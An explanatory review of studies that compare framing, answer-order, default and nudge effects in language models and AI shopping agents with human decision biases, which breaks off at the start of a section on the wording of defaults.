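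Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the source of the biases. The version trained to be a chatbot showed both biases. The version without that training and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. This suggests that chatbot training causes the biases, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

### What "no" combines

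A model that leans towards "no" isn't necessarily inclined to reject things. Haonan Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, points out that in a question ending "answer yes or no", the answer "no" combines three things: a word, the last option on the page and a negative verdict. (This Huang was not involved in Runoff.) The experiment therefore separates four influences on the answer:

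- Stance is how far the model favours the act itself, however the question is put.
- Word attachment is a pull towards the word "no".
- Position attachment is a pull towards an answer because of where it appears.
- Verdict attachment is a pull towards rejecting whatever the question proposes, whichever word or label expresses the rejection.

Huang's design varies the question and the order of the answers independently. Half the prompts ask whether the model approves of a given act, and half ask whether it opposes the act. In each half, "yes" comes first in some prompts and "no" in others.

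Suppose a model is neutral about an act and, without other influences, would endorse it with probability 0.50. Suppose also that an answer gains 0.10 in probability if it is the word "no" and 0.15 if it is printed last. (These numbers are invented.) "No" counts against the act when the question is whether the model approves of it, but in favour of the act when the question is whether the model opposes it.

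| Question | Order of answers | Probability of endorsing the act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do you approve? | yes, no | 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.25 |
| Do you approve? | no, yes | 0.50 − 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.55 |
| Do you oppose? | yes, no | 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.75 |
| Do you oppose? | no, yes | 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.45 |

The model's stance is the average of the four results, 0.50. Endorsement averages 0.40 for the "approve" questions and 0.60 for the "oppose" questions. The pull of the word is half that difference, 0.10. Endorsement averages 0.65 when the last answer favours the act and 0.35 when the last answer counts against it. The pull of the position is half that difference, 0.15.

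A test that always prints "yes" first would produce only the 0.25 and the 0.75. The model would seem to oppose the act under one question and support it under the other, but the data could not show why, because a pull of 0.25 towards the word "no", with no position effect, would produce the same two numbers. Asking the same questions thousands of times would not show which effect was responsible.

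Even with the full table, we can't tell whether a model favours the word "no" or favours rejecting what the question proposes, because "no" is always the negative answer. Huang therefore replaces the words with arbitrary labels. In some prompts A means yes and B means no, and in others the meanings are swapped. If a model is inclined to reject what the question proposes, its preference should move from B to A when the meanings switch.

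### What Huang found

Huang used twenty dilemmas, nineteen of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. The study included about 200,000 trials, and its yes/no tests covered five frontier models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Huang reports the pulls on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative numbers indicate a pull towards "no" or towards the last answer. On this scale, the total pull in the invented example is −0.50, which matches the gap between 0.25 and 0.75.

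Only the two Claude models had a substantial total pull. Sonnet's was −0.32, of which −0.18 came from position and −0.14 from the word. Haiku's was −0.86, with −0.33 from position and −0.53 from the word, so with "yes" printed first, its average endorsement of an act was 86 points lower when Huang asked whether it approved of the act than when asked whether it opposed it. The totals for GPT-5.5 and the two Gemini models were within about 0.04 of zero.

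The comparison between developers isn't quite even. The Claude figures come from runs without extended reasoning, whereas GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models always used some. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because Sonnet's total was still −0.21 with extended reasoning on. Haiku also refused to answer in 28% of trials, which its results exclude.

With the labels A and B, verdict attachment was close to zero for most models. Huang concludes that their bias depends on how the options appear on the page rather than on a tendency to reject. The evidence is weaker for Haiku, which had by far the largest bias. Its estimated verdict attachment was −0.16 with a margin of error of 0.20, so a moderate tendency to reject remains possible.

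Arbitrary labels also didn't remove position effects. Haiku's bias towards the last answer was −0.39 with "yes" and "no" in this part of the experiment, and −0.57 with A and B. A researcher who replaced the words to avoid the yes-no bias would still have to vary the order. People reading a list, by contrast, tend to favour the beginning.

The sizes of these effects depend on the exact wording of the question. When Huang gave Sonnet the original question from Cheung and colleagues, the total effect was only −0.12, and 0.01 remained after balancing the order, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.16. On that wording, order could account for the whole effect, although the results are also consistent with a modest effect of the word. The two studies also tested different models, so Huang's results can't establish what caused the bias in GPT-4o or Llama 3.1.

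### Stance and the two-parameter fit

To measure stance without yes/no answers, Huang had the models rate each act and its alternative. Huang used scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, made either end the favourable one, and used three different wordings. On a common scale from −1 to 1, a frontier model's ratings of the same dilemma typically varied by 0.12 to 0.21 across these versions. The ratings were thus fairly stable, including for the two Claude models whose yes/no answers were not.

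Huang then describes the yes/no answers with a simple formula:

*P* = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *P* is the probability of endorsing the act and θ is the model's stance from the ratings. The parameter *m*, which Huang calls framing susceptibility, is how far an irrelevant feature such as the order shifts the model along the scale of stances. The shift is towards endorsing the act in one version of the question and away from it in the other. The parameter *s*, or moral decisiveness, controls how abruptly the answer switches as the stance changes, and despite its name, a small *s* means a decisive model.

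Suppose *m* is 0.13 and *s* is 0.16, which are close to the values for Sonnet's position effect. If the model is neutral about a dilemma (θ = 0), it endorses the act with probability 0.69 in one version and 0.31 in the other, a gap of 38 points. If it clearly favours the act (θ = 0.6), the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, a gap of 4 points. The susceptibility is the same in both cases, but its effect is large only when the model is close to neutral.

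A small average bias can therefore mean either that the wording has little effect on a model or that the test contained few dilemmas on which the model was undecided. Fitting *m* and *s* is meant to distinguish these two explanations. It works less well when nearly all of a model's answers are close to 0 or 1, so Huang treats Gemini 3 Flash's near-zero susceptibility as uncertain.

The formula resembles the one for temperature, but *s* describes how the model's probabilities depend on its stance, not how the software draws an answer from them. In two small open models whose probabilities Huang could read directly, the sampling temperature came out at about 0.9 and 1.0, while *s* was between 0.27 and 0.30.

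Huang also dropped the yes/no format and had the models choose directly between the two courses of action. The bias was then below 0.1 for every model, and free-text answers were even more consistent. For most models these choices also agreed closely with the ratings, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.90, but the correlation for Gemini 3 Flash was only 0.31. This supports Huang's view that the yes/no format, rather than the need to choose, causes most of the shift. The shift still matters, because someone who asks Haiku a yes/no question about a dilemma gets an answer altered by the format.

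## Does describing the same outcomes as gains or losses change the choice?

The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. Respondents chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group read how many people each programme would save, and the other read how many would die.

| | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the risky one |
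| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

Both rows describe the same outcomes, because if 200 of the 600 survive, the other 400 die. The two programmes also save the same number of people on average. Yet the share of respondents who gambled differed by 50 percentage points between the two rows.

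### Prospect theory

The usual explanation is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky had proposed in 1979. According to this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each extra gain adds less value than the one before, and each extra loss hurts less than the one before. Losses also hurt more than gains of the same size please, which is known as loss aversion. A common way to write this is

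*v*(*x*) = *x*^α for gains, and *v*(*x*) = −λ(−*x*)^α for losses,

where α is between 0 and 1 and λ is greater than 1.

When the problem mentions lives saved, the natural reference point is that all 600 people die, so every survivor is a gain. If α is 0.5 (chosen for easy arithmetic), saving 200 people for certain is worth √200, or 14.1. The gamble is worth a third of √600, or 8.2, so the certain programme is better. When the problem mentions deaths, the reference point is that nobody has died yet, so every death is a loss. Losing 400 people for certain is worth −20λ and the gamble is worth two thirds of −λ√600, or −16.3λ, so the gamble is better.

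Loss aversion plays no part in this reversal, because λ multiplies both options in the second version. The change comes from the curve, which makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. (The full theory also has people weight probabilities unevenly, which this calculation leaves out.)

Prospect theory doesn't explain every framing effect equally well. In 1998 Levin, Schneider and Gaeth distinguished three types:

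- Risky-choice framing describes a certain option and a gamble in terms of either gains or losses, as in the disease problem.
- Attribute framing describes one feature of one thing positively or negatively. For example, people rate ground beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat".
- Goal framing describes either the benefits of doing something or the costs of not doing it, such as what a person gains from a medical check-up or risks by skipping it.

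These types of framing can work in opposite directions. In the disease problem, negative wording makes people more willing to take a risk. In attribute framing, negative wording makes the thing described less attractive, so people become less willing to choose a risky operation. Researchers therefore have to compare a model's framing effect with the human effect of the same type.

### Early tests on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

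Jones and Steinhardt gave GPT-3 versions of the disease problem that varied the population size, the probabilities, and the label and position of the risky option. When the chance of saving everyone was below one half, GPT-3 chose the risky programme in 11.3% of the "saved" prompts and 60.0% of the "die" prompts, which resembles the human result. When the chance was above one half, it mostly chose the risky programme under both wordings (84.4% and 93.8%).

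Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, wrote a new test of attribute framing because the disease problem had probably appeared in GPT-3.5's training data. The prompt described a medicine tried on 100 patients and mentioned either the 70 who improved or the 30 who did not. GPT-3.5 rated the medicine 5 out of 7 in all 11 runs with the positive wording and 4 in all 11 with the negative wording. People given nearly the same prompts averaged 5.2 and 4.6, so the model's shift was somewhat larger than theirs.

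Two later studies covered more models and topics. Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, took 1,000 real texts with a clear sentiment, recast each in a positive or negative light, and had people and eleven models judge the sentiment of the results. All the models responded somewhat as people did, with correlations of at least 0.52, and the GPT models matched people least well. Few studies compare people and models on identical materials, but this one tested judgements of sentiment rather than choices. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that prospect theory often predicted how models handled risky decisions, and that framing effects were far larger in military scenarios than in civilian ones. A model's response to one famous problem therefore doesn't reliably predict its response on another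 topic.

### Gains and losses in high-stakes advice

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of question people bring to a chatbot. In one example, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Both versions end by asking what the user should do.

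The researchers wrote 240 scenarios of this kind, covering health, finance, education and careers, and legal disputes. They gave each scenario four probabilities of success, from 20% to 80%, and three wordings (gain, loss and neutral), making 2,880 prompts. Two people checked that each pair of gain and loss versions described the same decision. Seven models then answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

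The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version, followed by "yes" to "uncertain". These two made up 92% of the changes, so when the advice changed, it was nearly always more negative in the loss version. This is the effect expected from attribute framing. It is the opposite of the result in the disease problem, where people who read about losses became more willing to gamble.

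GPT-4o-mini was an outlier, giving a different recommendation in 63% of cases. The other six models ranged from 22% to 33%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 23% and GPT-5 at 33%. The wording mattered most when success was unlikely. The loss wording raised the average risk rating by 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success, compared with 0.11 points at an 80% chance.

Random variation explains only a small part of the difference between gain and loss versions. Zhang and colleagues rewrote some of the scenarios in a more conversational style and ran each prompt three times on three of the models. The recommendations differed 7.1% of the time between two runs of the same prompt, and 34.3% of the time between the gain and loss versions of a scenario.

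The researchers also tried two remedies. The first was an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative, which reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 22.8%. The second replaced the gain or loss sentence with one that gave both probabilities, which reduced the rate to 6.7%.

The second remedy works because it makes the gain and loss prompts identical, so any remaining difference between the responses is noise. This is useful for a developer whose software can rewrite users' messages. But it isn't evidence that seeing both numbers makes a model resistant to framing. To test that, the experimenters would have to keep the original gain or loss sentence and add the missing number after it.

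The study has no human baseline, since nobody asked people to make the same decisions. Three people rated a sample of the models' replies without knowing which wording had produced them. On average, they thought the replies to the loss versions presented the action as slightly riskier (3.51 against 3.24 out of 5).

### Questions that suggest an answer

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) used "framing" in a broader sense in *Framing QA*. They collected 756 situations from law, medicine, finance and simulated robotics, and asked about each in many ways. In one legal example, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and doesn't know which office to name in the claim. The correct category is "courts", which some questions name ("Is this a courts question?"), while others name a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?"). Each also has a negative form, such as "This is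 not a courts question, correct?". Some versions add a premise that points towards one answer.

The nine open models averaged between 52% and 61% correct on yes/no questions. Kim and colleagues also computed a strict score, which counts a situation as correct only if the model answers every version of the question correctly. All nine models scored 0% on this measure. On multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was between 48% and 60%, and the strict score was between 1.4% and 35.2%.

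The 0% is less dramatic than it looks, partly because these models' average accuracy was already close to the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions. The strict test is also severe, since it requires correct answers to all of the roughly 63 questions about a situation. A model that was right 95% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would manage that in only 4% of situations. But a model with a stable opinion about each situation, right or wrong, would have a strict score equal to its average, so the gap between the two scores does show inconsistency.

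Part of that inconsistency may come from the negative questions. A person who disagrees with "This is not a courts question, correct?" might reply "No, it is" or "Yes, it is". Kim and colleagues count only "no" as correct, and they limited the models to eight tokens, which leaves little room to explain. Huang's work on yes/no answers, described in the previous section, gives another reason not to treat such errors as changes of opinion.

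The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret because they include a neutral question. The models got 55% to 62% of the neutral questions right. Naming the correct answer in the question raised accuracy to between 70% and 90%, and naming a wrong one lowered it for seven of the nine models. Naming a wrong answer in the question lowered accuracy more than a misleading premise did. Mistral 7B was right 85% of the time when a neutral question came with a misleading premise, but only 28% when the question named a wrong answer.

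These versions aren't equivalent descriptions in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. "Is this a courts question?" and "Is this a consumer question?" are different questions, and an added premise changes which evidence stands out. But each question has a correct answer, so a model that abandons it because the user suggested another has made a mistake even if the versions aren't equivalent. The study covers only direct answers from open models with up to 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how a frontier model that reasons before answering would do.

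### A vote with lives at stake

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a much larger shift. They tested 82 models from 11 families, with 20 runs per prompt. Each model had to choose between options A and B in a vote that decides who lives.

In the first prompt, which I'll call the individual prompt, every living human must choose A or B. Anyone who picks A will survive, and anyone who picks B will die if less than 50% of people pick B. In the collective prompt, anyone who picks B will die if more than 50% of people pick A, but everyone will survive if more than 50% pick B.

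The models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the individual prompt and 68.8% with the collective prompt. The Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. The Claude models never chose B under the individual prompt and never chose A under the collective one, although at least a quarter of their replies to each prompt contained no valid choice. Only the DeepSeek models, whose rate of choosing B rose from 25% to 35%, showed no significant change.

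Wang and Zhang are nearly right to describe the prompts as logically equivalent, and they list the outcomes to show that each voter survives under the same conditions. However, the prompts differ in which details the reader has to infer.

| | Individual prompt | Collective prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who votes? | Every living human | Not stated |
| Is A always safe? | Stated | Implied |
| Can everyone survive if some choose B? | Implied | Stated |
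| What if exactly half choose B? | Implied: everyone survives | Not stated |

The middle two rows matter more than the missing details about ties and voters, which probably have little effect. Only the individual prompt states that people who choose A are guaranteed to survive, and only the collective prompt mentions that everyone can survive. A careful reader could work out each fact from the prompt that omits it, but the models were told to reply with a single letter.

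Runs with visible thinking fit this explanation. Under the collective prompt, the models chose B in 25% of those runs and 81% of the others. But Wang and Zhang split their existing data instead of running the same models both ways, so the gap may come from differences between models.

People may also have a strategic reason to respond to the wording. Option A is always safe for the person choosing it, and the only reason to choose B is to help protect others who choose B. Whether that is worth the risk depends on how many people will choose B. If everyone reads the same prompt, its wording is evidence about how they will vote, just as the name "Wall Street Game" can be a clue to how the other player will behave. The models' choices support this, since B's share rose from 4.3% under the individual prompt, where anyone choosing B would have died, to 68.8% under the collective prompt, where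 everyone would have survived.

So the two prompts are almost logically equivalent, but they differ in content. The shift of 64.5 points is strong evidence that rewriting a prompt can reverse a model's choice in this kind of problem, but much weaker evidence that the models violate invariance. A better test would state every outcome in both prompts and change only the emphasis. Wang and Zhang also suggest that framing effects are larger when models can't communicate with each other, but they ran no condition in which models could communicate.

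### When a "frame" changes the facts

Westover (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Ethics*, used the word "framing" for changes that clearly fail this test. Westover gave 5,000 organisational dilemmas to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked whether the organisation should go ahead with an ethically questionable action. The dilemmas varied along six "framing dimensions", including how scarce the organisation's resources were, how severe the consequences would be and how fair the decision process was.

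Scarce resources raised the models' support for the action by 12.0 percentage points. Severe consequences reduced it by 11.3 points, and a fair process reduced it by 10.1, even though Westover had predicted that a fair process would raise it. But the two versions of each dimension describe different situations. In the scarcity example, the company has lost money for seven quarters in a row and may go bankrupt within two years, while in the alternative it has just reported record profits. In the severity example, 500 people lose their jobs, while in the alternative 15 employees have minor changes to their schedules.

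An adviser should take such facts into account. A model that gave the same advice about 500 redundancies as about 15 schedule changes would be worse, not more consistent. The study gives useful evidence of which facts influence these models and by how much. One might reasonably argue that the models give too much weight to financial trouble, but that is a disagreement about ethics, and the results don't show a framing effect.

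Westover also compares the effects with the disease problem, giving the human shift there as 22 points. The actual figure is 50 points, from 28% to 78%. (The 22 may be the percentage who chose the certain programme when the problem mentioned deaths.)

Some rewordings fall between these clear cases. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (*Framing Matters*, 2026) rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas in ways meant to preserve the facts, and reported that models changed their decision in 28.6% of cases on average. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". Someone deciding whether to remove the post would hardly agree that these describe the same thing, since "contested" leaves open whether the post is harmful.

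Hwang and colleagues compared their rewordings with plain paraphrases in the three small models they examined most closely. Paraphrasing alone changed about 18% of decisions. Rewriting a scenario to emphasise different values, which altered the meaning most, changed 36% to 47%. Making an option more vivid changed only 9% to 17%, no more than paraphrasing did.

### What a choice of words gives away

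Two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the frames are also equivalent in information, meaning that the listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which frame the speaker picked.

The ground beef example shows how such an inference could work. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the argument that "75% lean" implies that ground beef is usually less lean than this, while "25% fat" implies that it usually contains less fat. Suppose a shopper has no idea whether 75% is leaner than average and considers both possibilities equally likely. Suppose also that butchers use the word "lean" for 80% of beef that is leaner than average and 40% of beef that is fattier. (These numbers are invented.) On reading "lean",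 the shopper should raise the probability that this beef is leaner than average from 1/2 to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3.

A shopper who prefers lean beef then has a good reason to rate it higher. But if every butcher always uses "lean" because it sells better, the word carries no information, and the probability should stay at 1/2.

The wording can also be ambiguous. The original disease problem includes the statement "200 people will be saved" but doesn't mention the other 400. A reader may take this to mean at least 200, which is a reason to prefer the certain programme. Reading "400 people will die" as at least 400 is likewise a reason to avoid it. Jones and Steinhardt removed this ambiguity by writing "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", and GPT-3's answers still changed with the framing. The ambiguity therefore can't easily explain the result, although the word "exactly" may have affected GPT-3's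 answers less than it would a careful reader's.

### When the advice should stay the same

A patient's treatment shouldn't depend on how someone words the odds. If one hospital's leaflet gives the success rate of an operation and another gives the failure rate, two patients with the same illness and preferences should get the same advice. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of problem, in which two users express the same probability differently and get different recommendations.

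Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different situations. Sher and McKenzie's argument holds when the speaker chose the wording, knows something the listener doesn't, and would probably have used other words if the facts were different. For example, a doctor who tells a patient that an operation "works for 60% of people" may be signalling that this is a good result for such a serious illness, and a patient who then becomes more willing to have the operation may be responding sensibly to the doctor's judgement.

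The argument is weaker when the patient passes the figure on to a chatbot. The patient usually isn't an expert on the operation, so their choice between "60% chance of success" and "40% chance of failure" reveals little about whether it works. The wording could reveal something about the patient, such as a fear of failure, which might matter because the right decision depends partly on how the patient feels about risk. Zhang and colleagues accept that advice may reasonably vary when a user's preferences are unclear. But the patient may have copied the sentence from a leaflet, so if the wording suggests a preference, the model would do better to ask about it than to change its answer from "uncertain" to "no".

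The argument fails when the wording has nothing to do with the case. If a hospital's software uses the same template for every patient, the wording contains no information about this patient or operation. A model that knows this has no reason to respond to the wording. Responding to it may be a reasonable guess if the model doesn't know about the template, but the patient still gets worse advice if the guess is wrong. The hospital can avoid the problem by stating both probabilities in the template.

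## Do defaults and suggestions steer models more than people?

Defaults have some of the largest effects of any nudge in people. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 comparisons between options people had to actively choose and the same options already selected for them. Preselection raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points in the comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome. Results varied widely, with 46 clearly positive effects and two clearly negative ones. The true average may be smaller, since the estimate for structural nudges such as defaults fell sharply when Maier and colleagues corrected for publication bias.

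### Why people keep the default

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning default effects*, list three explanations for default effects:

- Effort: keeping the default takes no work, while changing it may mean filling in a form or comparing the alternatives.
- Implied recommendation: people take the default as a hint about what they ought to choose.
- Reference point: people treat the default as something they already have, so loss aversion makes them reluctant to give it up.

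Defaults can influence people in more than one way at once. Dinner and colleagues found in three experiments that the reference point can play a major role. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger default effects where people could see the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

The effort explanation doesn't apply to a model that replies with a single letter, since "A" takes no more work than "B". It could apply to an agent in an online shop, which may need extra clicks to change a preselected item. The agent doesn't get tired, but it might keep the default if its training rewarded finishing tasks in few steps.

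The idea that a default implies a recommendation applies more easily to models. A model has learned from text in which defaults are often sensible, and it may treat a preselected item as the user's earlier choice. Following the default can then be reasonable, just as it can be reasonable to infer something from a speaker's choice of words.

The reference-point explanation of default effects is the hardest to apply to a language model, because a model owns nothing and loses nothing by switching away from the default. It might still favour defaults as people do, because it learned from text written by people who feel such losses.

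An experimenter could separate these explanations by saying that a coin toss set the default, so that it no longer implies a recommendation, or by making every option take the same number of steps. Most experiments on models measure only the size of the default's effect.

### The basket game

The most direct comparison between models and people uses a game that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2023), in *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents*, designed for people. The player sees a table of baskets and prizes and has to choose one basket. The table says how many points each prize is worth, but hides how many of each prize a basket contains. Revealing one of these numbers usually costs 2 points. Here is a small invented example with the hidden numbers filled in:

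| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prize A (20 points each) | 4 | 8 |
| Prize B (10 points each) | 9 | 3 |
| Value of the basket | 170 | 190 |

A player who spends 4 points to reveal the row for prize A will see that basket 2 looks better, choose it and earn 186. Revealing all four numbers leads to the same choice but earns only 182. The hard part is knowing when to stop looking. A basket contains 0 to 10 of each prize, and the prizes' points always add up to 30, so random choices earn 150 points on average. The best possible strategy earns about 184.

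Callaway and colleagues tested four nudges:

- Default: before the player reveals anything, the game offers the basket with the most prizes, ignoring what they are worth. The player can accept or decline. In the example, the default is basket 1, with 13 prizes against 11, and accepting it earns 170.
- Suggestion: the game recommends a random basket and reveals its largest number for free, either at the start or after the player has made a provisional choice.
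- Highlighting: numbers in one randomly chosen row cost 1 point to reveal, while the others cost 3.
- Optimal nudge: the game reveals six numbers at the start, three of them selected using a model of how people search.

Cherep, Maes and Singh turned the game into text, with question marks for the hidden numbers and commands for revealing a number or choosing a basket. Their 2025 preprint, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, covers eight models. The version published in the journal PNAS in June 2026, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, covers 14, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Each model played about 300 games per nudge under each of three kinds of prompt, and the researchers compared the results with those of Callaway and colleagues' human players.

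### Following the default can pay

When the game offered a basket as the default, people chose it 88% of the time, compared with 51% when there was no default. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose the default every time, and GPT-5 Mini chose it 99% of the time. The strongest models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not differ significantly from people.

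The four models that always took the default did well out of it, as the earnings in the preprint show:

| | Points without a default | Points with a default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| o3-mini | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |

The models' earnings are identical because each took every default without paying to look at anything, and so earned the average value of the default baskets, which is close to the best possible result. Without a default, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini did no better than random choice, so taking the default helped them a lot. With a default, people earned slightly less than these models, though the difference could be due to chance.

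So a model can be more sensitive to a nudge than people are without making worse decisions. But the researchers chose the defaults by a helpful rule, and a model that accepts any default would have earned the same, so the results don't show that these models recognised a good one. If a shop preselected its most profitable product, a model that accepts any default would presumably accept that too.

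People weren't very discriminating either. According to the preprint, they accepted the default about as often when it was the best basket as when it wasn't. They would have had to pay to find out whether it was the best.

### Suggestions and highlighted rows

Suggestions are a better test of whether a player follows a cue regardless of its value, because the game picks the suggested basket at random. People took 35% of early suggestions and 25% of late ones. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini, took early suggestions significantly more often than people did. Many models took 42% to 77% of late suggestions, but o3-mini took only 7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13%. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were again close to people.

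Taking suggestions didn't raise earnings, whereas taking defaults did. People earned 171 points without suggestions, 171 with early ones and 174 with late ones. Most models earned between 137 and 166 with suggestions. But many models also earned less than people when there were no suggestions, so following bad advice doesn't explain the whole gap.

With highlighting, people started with the cheap row 94% of the time when it belonged to the most valuable prize and 57% of the time when it didn't. Several models hardly distinguished between the two cases. When another prize was worth more, GPT-5 Mini still started with the cheap row 95% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 91%.

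Some of those choices were sensible, though. Suppose the prizes are worth 14, 13 and 3 points, and the cheap row belongs to the prize worth 13. With five baskets, revealing that row costs 5 points, while the row for the prize worth 14 costs 15. Starting with the cheap row is then a good idea, but the experiment counts it as following a bad cue. Highlighting also changes a price, not just the presentation.

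Revealing well-chosen numbers helped both people and most models earn more. People's earnings rose from 163 points with six random numbers to 175 with the optimal nudge, and GPT-5's rose from 172 to 180. GPT-4o Mini stayed between 130 and 138 whichever numbers it was shown, so a model that readily follows nudges may still use information poorly. Cherep and colleagues conclude that earnings alone are a poor measure of how a model decides, because models with similar earnings can search in very different ways.

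### Defaults in a web shop

The strongest models behaved much like people in the basket game, but newer models may still follow defaults. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It adapted a human experiment in which shoppers buy groceries for a meal with friends. Each agent used a web browser to choose between two products in each of six categories, such as tomatoes and milk.

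In the default condition, the shop preselected one product in each category. The researchers preselected one set of products for half of the agents and the other set for the rest, so without a default effect agents would have kept the preselected product half of the time. They kept it about 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% with a high reasoning setting. Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly to the default than people had in the original experiment.

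The user in this experiment stated no preference, so a default could have a large effect. An agent with no reason to prefer one carton of milk over another loses little by keeping the one in the basket. Keeping it also saves a click, so the experiment can't show whether the agent was saving effort or treating the default as a recommendation. The result would be more worrying if the user had asked for the cheapest product and the agent had kept an expensive one.

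In another condition, the shop marked one product in each category as having the highest customer satisfaction. Agents chose the marked product 96% to 98% of the time. The label is some evidence of quality, so nearly any shopper with no other information could justify following it.

### Prices, ratings and sales messages

Real product pages give agents several cues at once. To test the relative influence of these cues, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built ABxLab, a program that alters web pages before an agent sees them. They tested 17 models in a simulated shop. Each agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put the better one in its basket.

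In some trials, the program added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" below one product's name. It used ten such messages, including an expert recommendation, a warning that the product couldn't be returned, and a "buy one, get one free" offer. Thirty people also each made 50 choices between the same pairs of products.

The table gives the change in the probability of choosing a product, in percentage points, for people and four of the models:

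| | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 Nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seen first | 4 | 17 | −9 | −2 | 89 |
| Higher rating | 5 | 62 | 47 | 49 | 3 |
| Lower price | 9 | 25 | 33 | 34 | −1 |
| Added message | 10 | 13 | 37 | 31 | 1 |
| Added message, with equal ratings and prices | not tested | 53 | 56 | 56 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the first product it was shown, and almost nothing else affected its choice. The other three models responded most to ratings. Irrelevant details again mattered most when little else separated the options. When the researchers gave both products the same rating and price, the added messages had much larger effects, as did the order for many models. Most of those models favoured the second product, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for it grew from 2 points to 47.

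Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased. That is fair for the effects of order, but less fair for feature sensitivity, which is how strongly choices respond to attributes such as price and ratings. A shopper who knows nothing about the user's tastes has good reason to prefer a cheaper or better-rated product. Some of the added messages also gave real reasons to choose a product. A free second item changes what the customer gets, and a recommendation from Wirecutter, a product-review site, is evidence of quality. The Wirecutter recommendation had the largest effect of the ten messages.

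It is still a problem if a tiny advantage decides which product an agent chooses. In a further experiment with larger differences in price and rating, the researchers found that the size of the difference mattered surprisingly little. The agents seemed to follow simple rules, such as choosing the higher rating and then the lower price, instead of weighing how much better or cheaper a product was.

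The comparison with people is useful because people and models saw the same products, but it probably exaggerates the difference in suggestibility. With only 30 people, three of the four human effects were too small to distinguish from zero. People also differ in their tastes, and a message will change the choices only of those without a strong preference. A model is a single chooser that answers many times, so if it is nearly indifferent, the same message can change most of its answers.

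The researchers used a low temperature of 0.1 where they could, which may widen the gap further. But they ran OpenAI's reasoning models at 1, and o3 still favoured the higher-rated product by 78 points, so temperature can't explain all of the difference.

Telling the agent what the user wanted had a large effect. In tests on six models, the message had almost no effect when the prompt said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, but the agents followed it almost every time when the prompt said that the user valued them highly. This suggests that the agents use such cues partly to fill in preferences the user hasn't stated. Stating preferences is therefore a simple protection, although a single stated preference can outweigh everything else. An agent told that the user has a tight budget may give up a lot of quality to save a little money.

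### The wording of a default

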